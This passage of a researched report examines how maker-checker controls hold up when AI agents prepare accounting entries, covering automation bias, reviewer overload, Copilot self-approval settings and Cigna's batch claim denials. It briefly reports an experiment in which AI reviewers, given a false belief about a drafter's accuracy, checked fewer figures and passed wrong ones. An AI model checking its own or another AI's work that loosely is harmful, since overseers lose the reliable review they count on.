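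The zero is less impressive than it looks because no language model took part in the test, and the authors acknowledge that they expected perfect results from a mandatory mechanism. They also built the version that let 20 attacks through, so that number does not show how often real systems fail. The test does show that the place of the check matters, because a check that runs before the payment cannot catch a change made after the check unless the payment system checks again.

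An approval tied to exactly $7.8 million would have blocked Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders.

### The person who configures the agent

A dishonest employee who can write an agent's instructions can misuse its permissions without holding them himself. Suppose a payables manager has a friend with a consulting firm. He adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it to accept the firm's invoices without a purchase order. Every month the agent drafts a payment to the firm and the manager approves it. The company's records show the agent as preparer and the manager as reviewer, but the manager made both decisions.

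Under COSO's rule that whoever configures an agent should not approve or review its output, a manager could edit the agent's prompt or approve the payments, but not both. The company only has to treat writing a prompt as one of the duties to separate. Uniqus Consultech wants one person to write each prompt and another to approve it, and calls an untracked edit "an unauthorized program change that happens to be written in English".

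The rule helps with honest mistakes too. Someone who believes all freight invoices belong in one expense account will write that into the prompt and see nothing wrong when the agent follows it.

In a small accounting department, however, the person who configured the agent may be the only one who understands it well enough to review its work. COSO wants reviewers to be both competent and separate, and such a company may have to choose between the two. Uniqus Consultech accepts that smaller companies will combine some roles, as long as someone independent can still challenge the result.

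Some agents also change as reviewers correct them. The underlying model may stay the same, but the corrections are saved in the agent's memory or its set of examples. A reviewer who recodes fifty invoices has then partly configured the agent whose work she approves. Uniqus Consultech advises companies to define what may update automatically and to exclude thresholds and permissions.

### When one person asks and the same person approves

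An employee can direct an agent with a single request, without changing its settings. For example, a payables supervisor types "pay the packaging company its $48,000", the agent prepares the payment, and the supervisor approves it. Whether this satisfies a maker-checker control depends on whether the agent or the supervisor counts as the maker.

One answer is that the supervisor is the maker and someone else must approve, because she chose the supplier and the amount and the agent only filled in the form. A human clerk might have questioned a payment to an unfamiliar firm or mentioned it to the controller, but a company can't count on an agent to do either. The supervisor is also a poor check on her own mistakes. If she has $48,000 in mind when the company owes $38,000, she will approve $48,000.

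The other answer is that the AI is the maker, so one human is enough. This is reasonable when the agent finds the invoice and reads the amount itself, and the supervisor then compares the payment with the invoice. She had no part in any mistake the agent made, and the company does not have to pay another person to check the payment.

GitHub, where many programmers store and review code, had to choose between these answers. A proposed code change is called a pull request, and many projects require one or more people to approve it before it takes effect. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can write a change and open the pull request. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked for the change may approve it, but that approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer must also approve. GitHub therefore treats the person who gave the instruction as a maker,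 and its software enforces the rule.

GitHub has since made it easier to use fewer human checks. By default, a person must approve before automated workflows run on Copilot's changes, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), from March, announced that administrators could waive that step. Less than six months later, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required number. Administrators can restrict the setting to certain files, and new code cancels the approval, much as a changed bank account would invalidate a payment token.

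Both settings are off by default. GitHub did not say in its announcement whether Copilot can approve a pull request that it wrote. If it can, a project that requires one approval could count Copilot's approval but not that of the person who requested the change, even though she might be the only human who had read it.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That could exempt many of the authorities most likely to use such systems.

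Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two people who must verify a match. The AI is in effect the maker and the operator is a checker, but a second checker is still required. GitHub would not count the operator as a checker at all. Both rules involve at least two people, provided the GitHub project requires one human approval. The EU rule requires more of the operator, who must verify the match herself to count as a checker.

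The two-person rule is not yet in force. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification. It will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2028. The two-person rule does not cover an accounting agent, but it shows that lawmakers wanted a second human for some AI decisions even when the first human had no part in making them.

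A company could settle the question for each payment by looking at where the details came from. If the supervisor supplied the supplier, the amount or the bank account, she is a maker of that payment and a colleague should approve it. If the agent took all three from records she cannot edit, one approval may be enough for modest sums. When an agent runs on a schedule and nobody requests the individual payment, whoever configured the agent comes closest to having given the instruction, and COSO's rule already bars that person from approving.

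### Wrong numbers in authorized entries

Access rules stop unauthorized actions, but they do not catch a wrong number in an entry the agent was allowed to make. In the case of the $2.1 million freight accrual, the agent had permission to draft the entry and the reviewer had permission to approve it. Nobody created a supplier or moved any money, so the accounting software had no violation to block, and the accounts were wrong by $900,000. A token would not have helped, because it would have tied the approval to exactly $2.1 million. Gong and colleagues likewise leave accounting classification to evidence and judgment outside their system.

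Defenders of the view can reply that limits on an agent's authority limit the losses it can cause. If a company can show that an agent's errors could never reach a material amount, it has a good argument that a weakness in its review of the agent's work is not a material weakness.

The cap has to cover the total an agent posts, however. Suppose an agent may post entries of up to $20,000 without review, and posts 400 a month. Only 45 wrong entries at the limit would reach $900,000, and the most it could misstate in a month is $8 million. A combined limit of $100,000 a month would be much safer, but the exposure would still depend on how soon someone finds the errors. With a reliable monthly check, no more than $100,000 is at risk at a time, but if the first such check comes at year-end, the exposure is $1.2 million.

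Limiting what an agent posts also does not address omissions, such as the missing accrual in COSO's example.

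## Whether human reviewers find the errors in AI-prepared work

Access limits don't stop an agent from putting a wrong number in an entry it is allowed to make, so a reviewer has to catch the error. People who hold the four views expect different things of reviewers. Accountants who would keep existing controls assume reviewers will find most errors if they look at the documents. Sceptics doubt this when reviewers can't judge how the AI reached its figure. Those who would test the whole system expect reviewers to find a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Those who would restrict the agent's authority want to limit the damage from errors that reviewers miss.

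Reviewers at large accounting firms have missed AI errors. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* mentions a US$200 billion error at EY Canada and invented citations in reports by Deloitte and KPMG. It argues that an analytical review of the figures would have exposed the EY error, and that checking the sources would have exposed the invented citations. Such cases don't show what share of errors reviewers find, because firms rarely publicize the ones they catch. Experiments can measure that share because the researchers know where the errors are.

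### Automation bias and lapses of attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

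Suppose the agent enters the packaging supplier's $48,000 invoice as $84,000. One reviewer opens the invoice, sees $48,000, and approves the entry anyway because she assumes the system added a freight charge from another source. She shows automation bias by giving the system's figure more weight than the invoice. Another reviewer approves the entry because it is his sixtieth of the afternoon and he has stopped reading. This lapse of attention would have let a clerk's error through just as easily.

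People's performance declines over a long period of monitoring, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In practice, this is hard to separate from a related pattern, automation complacency. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) explains that people who monitor a highly reliable system check it less as its failures become rarer.

A shorter queue might help the inattentive reviewer, but it would do little for the one who believed the screen over the invoice. The company's log shows the same approval for both. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted a response as automation bias when it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That measure is reasonable for residents, who must give their own answer, but an accounting reviewer may only have to click "approve". *Automation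 Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly notes that legally proving a psychological bias usually takes several data points. A company could at least record whether the reviewer opened the invoice.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

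| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a much higher error rate than most companies would accept for routine invoices.

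A more recent experiment, *EduPanel* (2026), came closer to measuring how often reviewers detect errors. The researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They disagreed more often with larger errors, catching 29% of those that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest errors.

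The experts also rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognized that the AI's ratings were doubtful. If a reviewer doubts an incorrect accrual but approves it anyway, the error still reaches the ledger. A control's detection rate should therefore count only errors that the reviewer acts on.

People may let errors stand partly because acting on them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people corrected labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra work, or when they had a favorable attitude to AI. Many approval screens also make it harder to act on an error, because approving takes one click while rejecting means writing an explanation and perhaps calling a supplier.

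Other studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Studies that did find the bias in such experts had much weaker evidence for it.

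This gives some support for keeping existing controls, since accountants are experts with a stake in the result. But the survey covers few studies, and Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

### What Choi and Xie found among accountants

The best-known field study of accountants using generative AI is a 2025 working paper by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms, using data from a company that sells AI accounting software. The software suggests how to classify each transaction and attaches a confidence score.

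Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, and their firms closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes Choi and Xie's paper at length, also reports a 12% increase in the number of ledger accounts the accountants used. Choi and Xie treat this as a sign of better reporting, because more accounts allow more detail. It is an indirect measure, since an accountant can record an expense in a very specific but wrong account.

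Their findings on when accountants intervened matter more for maker-checker controls. According to CFO Dive, experienced accountants intervened more often than less experienced ones when the AI's confidence was low. The Stanford Graduate School of Business says junior staff are more likely to accept the AI's output at face value, even when the software flags it as uncertain. Choi and Xie are slightly more cautious, writing that less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low", or may make too little use of its suggestions.

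MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* quotes another of their findings, that accountants as a whole "tend to still follow AI's suggestions" when the AI suggests diverging categories for an uncertain transaction. Of those surveyed, 62% said they worried about errors in AI-generated reporting, so worry alone may not make people check.

Experienced accountants were also more selective about where they used AI. Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorizing transactions and 3% less for accruals. They may have seen that wrong accruals are harder to spot than wrong categories. That would fit the sceptics' claim that a reviewer needs to understand the work, although the figures are only correlations.

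How often an accountant intervenes doesn't measure what share of the errors she catches, because she may approve a wrong entry that the AI scored highly or replace a correct category with a wrong one.

The firms also chose whether to use AI, and well-run firms may have adopted it sooner. Choi and Xie recognized this problem in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the public registration of their planned experiment, which would randomly assign 50 accountants to work with AI and 50 to work without it. In a pilot, the participants with AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This is good evidence that a person with AI can do better at this task than a person alone, but a controller can't tell from it what share of the AI's mistakes the person caught.

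### Auditors reviewing work that someone else prepared

Auditors can be less skeptical when they inherit work, even without AI. In an experiment, Joseph Brazel of North Carolina State University and three colleagues compared auditors who developed a data test themselves with auditors who inherited one. When the test turned up a warning sign of fraud, those who had inherited it were less likely to respond skeptically, according to NC State's summary. The researchers suggest that these auditors felt less ownership of the test. When an AI agent takes over a clerk's work, the remaining accountant is in a similar position because she inherits everything she reviews.

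*Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* similarly found that audit staff assessed risks less accurately when their workpapers, the documents in which auditors record their work, came already filled in. A reviewer checking a proposed accrual also starts with an answer already filled in, whether a person or a model prepared it.

Some auditors make the opposite mistake and discount high-quality AI-supported advice. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, reports experiments in which auditors did this defensively when they felt that their own AI skills were inadequate. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) adds that the participants were highly experienced and ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills.

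Experience seems to help people notice when the AI is wrong, but it may also make them less willing to accept its work when it is right. A company that measures only how often reviewers override the AI would give them credit for rejecting correct work as well as for catching errors.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, and concluded that rarity made the searchers' performance "disturbingly inaccurate". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in laboratory searches of this kind, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one search in ten contains a target.

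The effect also occurs among professionals. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that placed the same images in two settings. The participants missed 30% of the cancers when the images came up during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when many of the images in a set showed cancer. Because the images and the mammographers' training were the same in both settings, the difference probably came from how often they expected to find cancer.

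People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An accounting reviewer who sees miscoded expenses every day might therefore keep finding them but miss the one invoice a year that is in the wrong currency.

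Adding reviewers does not reliably catch more errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority answer of seven students raised the miss rate.

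If each person finds a target with probability *p*, and their judgments are independent, a majority of three finds it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This is higher than *p* only when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 48.9% it is about 48.4%, so voting slightly lowers accuracy.

A maker-checker control normally lets any one reviewer stop an entry, so two reviewers who each miss 51.1% of errors would together miss about 26% if their misses were independent. But because errors are rare, both reviewers are inclined to say that nothing is wrong, so their misses are unlikely to be independent.

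Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people who rarely see a target start to answer too fast, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct their last response. In later experiments with realistic luggage X-rays, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even with the chance to correct. A reviewer should still be able to take back a hasty approval before the entry posts, since this costs the company little.

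### How many errors remain after review

The number of errors that remain depends on both the AI and the reviewer:

residual errors = items × error rate × (1 − detection rate).

Suppose a company replaces its AI system with one that makes a tenth as many errors, and its reviewers become less alert because they find fewer. The detection rates in this table are assumptions.

| | Older AI | Better AI |
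|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 70 | 4 |
| Errors that remain | 30 | 6 |

The accounts are better, although the reviewers contribute much less. The pattern is the same with the mammographers' detection rates of 88% and 70%, where the remaining errors fall from 12 to 3.

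A smaller improvement in the AI can leave the company worse off. If the error rate falls only to 0.5% and detection drops to 30%, 35 errors remain instead of 30. Below an error rate of 0.3%, the company is better off even if the reviewers catch nothing, because the AI makes fewer than 30 errors. Between 0.3% and 1%, the result depends on the share of errors the reviewers catch, which the company can know only by measuring it.

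The size of the errors also matters. The 30 remaining errors would total $60,000 if they averaged $2,000, but the 6 errors would total $900,000 if they averaged $150,000, which could be material. Better models may well remove misread digits first and leave the bad estimates, which tend to be larger errors. But reviewers find larger errors more easily, as the teaching experts did. Error counts alone can't show which effect is stronger, so a company should record the dollar amounts too.

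False alarms also become a bigger problem as the AI improves. Suppose reviewers catch 44% of errors and object to 10% of correct items, as in *EduPanel*. Among 10,000 items with a 1% error rate, they would raise 44 correct objections and 990 mistaken ones. At a 0.1% error rate, they would raise about 4 correct objections and 999 mistaken ones. Reviewers whose objections are almost always wrong have good reason to stop objecting. Comparing an invoice with an entry should produce far fewer false alarms than rating a teaching video, but judging an estimate may not.

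Detection can fall even when the reviewer has no bias. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI's draft until another minute of checking would cost more than it is likely to save. If κ is the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes to repair it and *c* the minutes it costs if it escapes, the worker stops when the chance of a remaining error falls to

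*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%. In 10,000 drafts, the worker leaves about 85 errors whether the AI is wrong on 10% of them (she finds about 915 of 1,000 errors) or 1% (she finds about 15 of 100). As long as the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, improving the AI makes her faster but doesn't make the final work more accurate. Below that rate, she sensibly stops checking.

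This model assumes that the reviewer treats all the harm from an escaped error as her own, but an accountant who never hears about the restatement may not. If an escaped error does harm equal to 1,000 hours of work, *q*† falls to about 0.008%, and a careful reviewer should check nearly everything. The company can therefore raise detection by making sure the reviewer knows how much harm an error would do.

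Overconfidence in the AI does more harm. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more accurate than it is lets through ten times as many errors, as long as she still checks at all. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking figures against SEC filings. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. Because the reviewers were not people, the experiment shows only that the effect the model predicts can occur.

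### Remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers have found that people rely less on an AI system when they have to decide before seeing its answer. Psychologists call this kind of step cognitive forcing. For the December freight accrual, the reviewer could write down her own estimate from the number of shipments and the latest prices before seeing the agent's figure of $2.1 million. If her estimate is $2.9 million, she and the agent's owner would need to explain the difference.

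*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for accountants based partly on this idea, but does not assume that the benefit carries over to accounting. It warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality, or make people stick to a mistaken first answer.

People may also defer to the AI after making their own decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed their first readings after seeing the AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The first answer is still useful as a record, because without it nobody could tell that the reviewer had changed her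 mind.

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence scores helps some of them. In Choi and Xie's study, experienced accountants used the scores, but juniors seem to have used them less well. The company has to test these scores first, as it does the scores that decide whether an agent may post an entry. Otherwise, reviewers might skip the entries they should examine.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of an AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For an invoice, the most useful explanation is probably the invoice itself, shown next to the entry with the amount highlighted. A paragraph on why the AI is confident gives the reviewer more to read but no new evidence.

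Brazel and his colleagues tried telling auditors how a data test had been developed. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that this worked less well than having auditors develop the test, but substantially better than giving them little explanation. A company could do the same by telling reviewers which records its agent reads and which it does not. If the freight reviewer had known that the agent could not see the logistics team's email, she might have asked the team about surcharges.

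Attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. It also increased false alarms.

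Epping and colleagues had more success in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for pay or prizes. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. People received feedback on a separate set of images, in which the researchers set that share at either 20% or 50%. The researchers also asked for either a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Balanced feedback and probability answers both reduced misses, and statistically correcting the probabilities reduced errors further.

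An accounting team could use the second idea without planting any errors. It would ask reviewers to estimate the probability that each unusual entry is wrong, and send entries above a set probability to a colleague. A reviewer who sees a 20% chance that an entry is wrong would probably approve it if she could only approve or reject.

### How far these results apply to accounting

The direction of these findings probably applies to accounting more than their size does. Radiologists and luggage screeners search an image for something that may not be there. An accountant matching an invoice compares two amounts, and the document shows for certain whether they agree. If she opens it, she should catch a larger share of errors than a radiologist reading mammograms. Reviewing an estimate is more like reading a mammogram, because the evidence is incomplete and experts may disagree.

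Most experiments also present reviewers with far more errors than they would see in a working accounting system. If the prevalence effect holds for accountants, these experiments overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in daily work. But the participants usually have less at stake than an accountant whose name is on the approval, which could make the experiments understate it. None of the studies of accountants and auditors above measured how often reviewers caught errors in AI-prepared entries.

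*How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* proposes two experiments on auditors that may provide more evidence. Holmstrom and Peters predict that automating work with generative AI will lower auditors' own motivation and therefore the quality of their later judgments.

Researchers could also copy a design from education. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and labeled the score as a person's or an AI's. An accounting version would show reviewers the same wrong accrual, labeled as prepared by a person or by an AI, with the supporting documents one click away. If reviewers missed it equally often under both labels, the AI label would not explain the misses, and companies would have to ask how well their reviews catch errors in human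 work.

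## What happens to review when volume outgrows the reviewers

Reviewers miss some errors even when they have time to look, and AI can prepare work much faster than people can check it. Suppose a reviewer has 120 hours a month and spends five minutes on each item, enough to open the invoice and compare it with the entry. She can check 1,440 items a month. If an AI system prepares 10,000 in that month and she has to approve them all, she has about 43 seconds for each.

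Her company has four choices:

| Choice | In this example | Effect on the control |
|---|---|---|
| Spend less time on each item | 43 seconds each | Every entry has an approval, but errors that take longer to find get through |
| Review fewer items | 1,440 reviewed, 8,560 not | No maker-checker control operates on the 8,560 |
| Hire reviewers | Seven people instead of one | The control works as before if the new reviewers are equally competent |
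| Slow the AI down | 1,440 items a month | The control works as before, but the company loses most of the speed it paid for |

If the company chooses none of these, the queue grows by 8,560 items a month until a reporting deadline arrives and someone clears it in a hurry, which in practice amounts to the first option.

Skimming everything can catch more errors than checking a sample properly. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 items are wrong and the reviewer finds 70% of errors when she spends five minutes on each item. A random sample of 1,440 items would contain about 14 errors, and she would find 10 of them. Skimming all 10,000 would catch more if she found over 10 of the 100 errors. She probably would for misread invoice amounts if the invoice is on the same screen, but probably not for estimates. However, skimming leaves all 10,000 items recorded as reviewed, whereas after sampling the company's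 records show that nobody reviewed 8,560 of them, so management and the auditor know those items need some other control.

A second sign-off doesn't add capacity unless the company also adds people. Two accountants who split the 10,000 items have about 86 seconds per item. If both must approve every item, they are back to 43 seconds.

### A software company that doubled its output

The effect of volume on review is easiest to measure in software, where companies record every proposed change, who approved it and whether anyone later undid it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that, within a year, AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

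The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Across the company the volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. This table applies those percentages to every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025 and the 310 it had later:

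| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that people commented on rose roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. We would expect this if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest without it. But a reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. AI review tools may have left people less to comment on, since they covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

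Reviewers at this company did not check the AI's work less closely than other work. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review. After the announcement, the AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. The shortage of attention seems to have affected all changes alike. In an accounting department, a large volume of AI-prepared invoice matches might similarly take review time away from the few manual journal entries, which may well be riskier.

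Evidence from other companies and projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined 224 organizations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents attracted more comments on average than human ones, and suggests that reviewers engage with them more actively. Comment counts can overstate human review, though. At He's company, review bots wrote about half of all comments, which the researchers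 then excluded.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues looked for damage from the thinner review and found little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. The data support their conclusion that quality did not suddenly drop.

The merge rate is weak evidence about review, because reviewers who approve everything keep it high whether the code is good or bad. The revert rate is better, since someone has to find a problem after the merge, but it misses problems nobody noticed and bugs that developers fixed without reverting the original change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.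 However, they found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored work, which is some evidence against the extra fixes being for new defects.

Rates would also stay flat if human review had never caught many defects, or if the AI reviewers caught as many as people used to. Neither would be bad news for the company. But rates would look the same if defects were accumulating and nobody had found them yet.

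A controller who tracks reversed journal entries has the same problem. If the share of entries that staff reverse stays at 0.5% while volume triples, the review may be working as well as before, or the same tired reviewers may be missing more errors. The controller has one advantage over the software company, because bank statements and suppliers' bills come from outside and expose some errors the reviewers missed.

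The company in He's study eased the load on its reviewers by sending more changes to AI reviewers and, late in the period, approving some automatically. Infineo, a financial technology company, still requires a person to approve pull requests. Its security chief, Tony Garcia, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that its AI can generate dozens of pull requests in a day and that people approve them just to get them done. He is building agents to pick out the ones a person should look at. This is one executive's impression, but he has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in his own controls.

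### Cigna's batches of claim denials

The health insurer Cigna had this problem years before generative AI. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had drawn up a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. An algorithm that applied a fixed rule, not a language model, compared each claim with the list and flagged mismatches, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches.

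According to internal documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is about 104 doctors each reviewing for 120 hours a month over the two months. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

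More time might not have helped much without more information. One patient, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and decided the test was justified, and Cigna paid. Former employees said the doctors who signed PxDx denials never saw patient records. If so, a doctor who spent five minutes on the same screen would still not have seen the record that the outside reviewer relied on.

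Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

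That defense has some force, because comparing two codes with a written policy is a narrow check and can be quick. A company should judge the time per item against what the reviewer is supposed to find. But 1.2 seconds, if the figure is right, is barely long enough to read the two codes, and if a doctor only confirms a match the software has already made, her signature adds almost nothing.

Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. A low appeal rate doesn't show that few denials were wrong, just as a low revert rate doesn't show that few changes were wrong, because it leaves out patients who pay a wrongly rejected bill without appealing.

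Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for denial of benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their insurance claims. The two surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefit plans and that it violated California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs argue that California requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary.

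One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). Cigna would respond in January 2027 under the timetable both sides proposed (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. No court has yet decided whether signing denials in batches counts as a doctor's review.

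### Accounting teams in the same position

Garner Health, which uses Claude for its reconciliations and monthly close, has four accountants. If each spent 120 hours a month on review, at five minutes an item, together they could check 5,760 items. They also have other work, so they can actually check fewer. CFO Upside doesn't report how many entries Claude prepares, so outsiders can't tell whether there are more than the accountants can review.

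Garner's finance chief, Jake Shuster, seems to expect his accountants to spend much of their time designing the process. He told CFO Upside that they must turn their knowledge of good work into "really automated processes". He is also working toward the rigor of a public company, and has switched auditors to PwC and adopted more capable accounting software. If Garner ever needs an auditor's opinion on its controls, it will have to show which entries the four accountants review and which controls cover the rest.

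In Choi and Xie's study, accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients than those who didn't, so if both groups worked the same hours, the AI users had about 35% less time for each client. They probably saved much of that time on data entry, and may have spent as long on review as before. The workload is more worrying in the example about moral crumple zones, where one person approves 300 AI proposals a day and would need 25 hours to spend five minutes on each.

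### Limits on a reviewer's load

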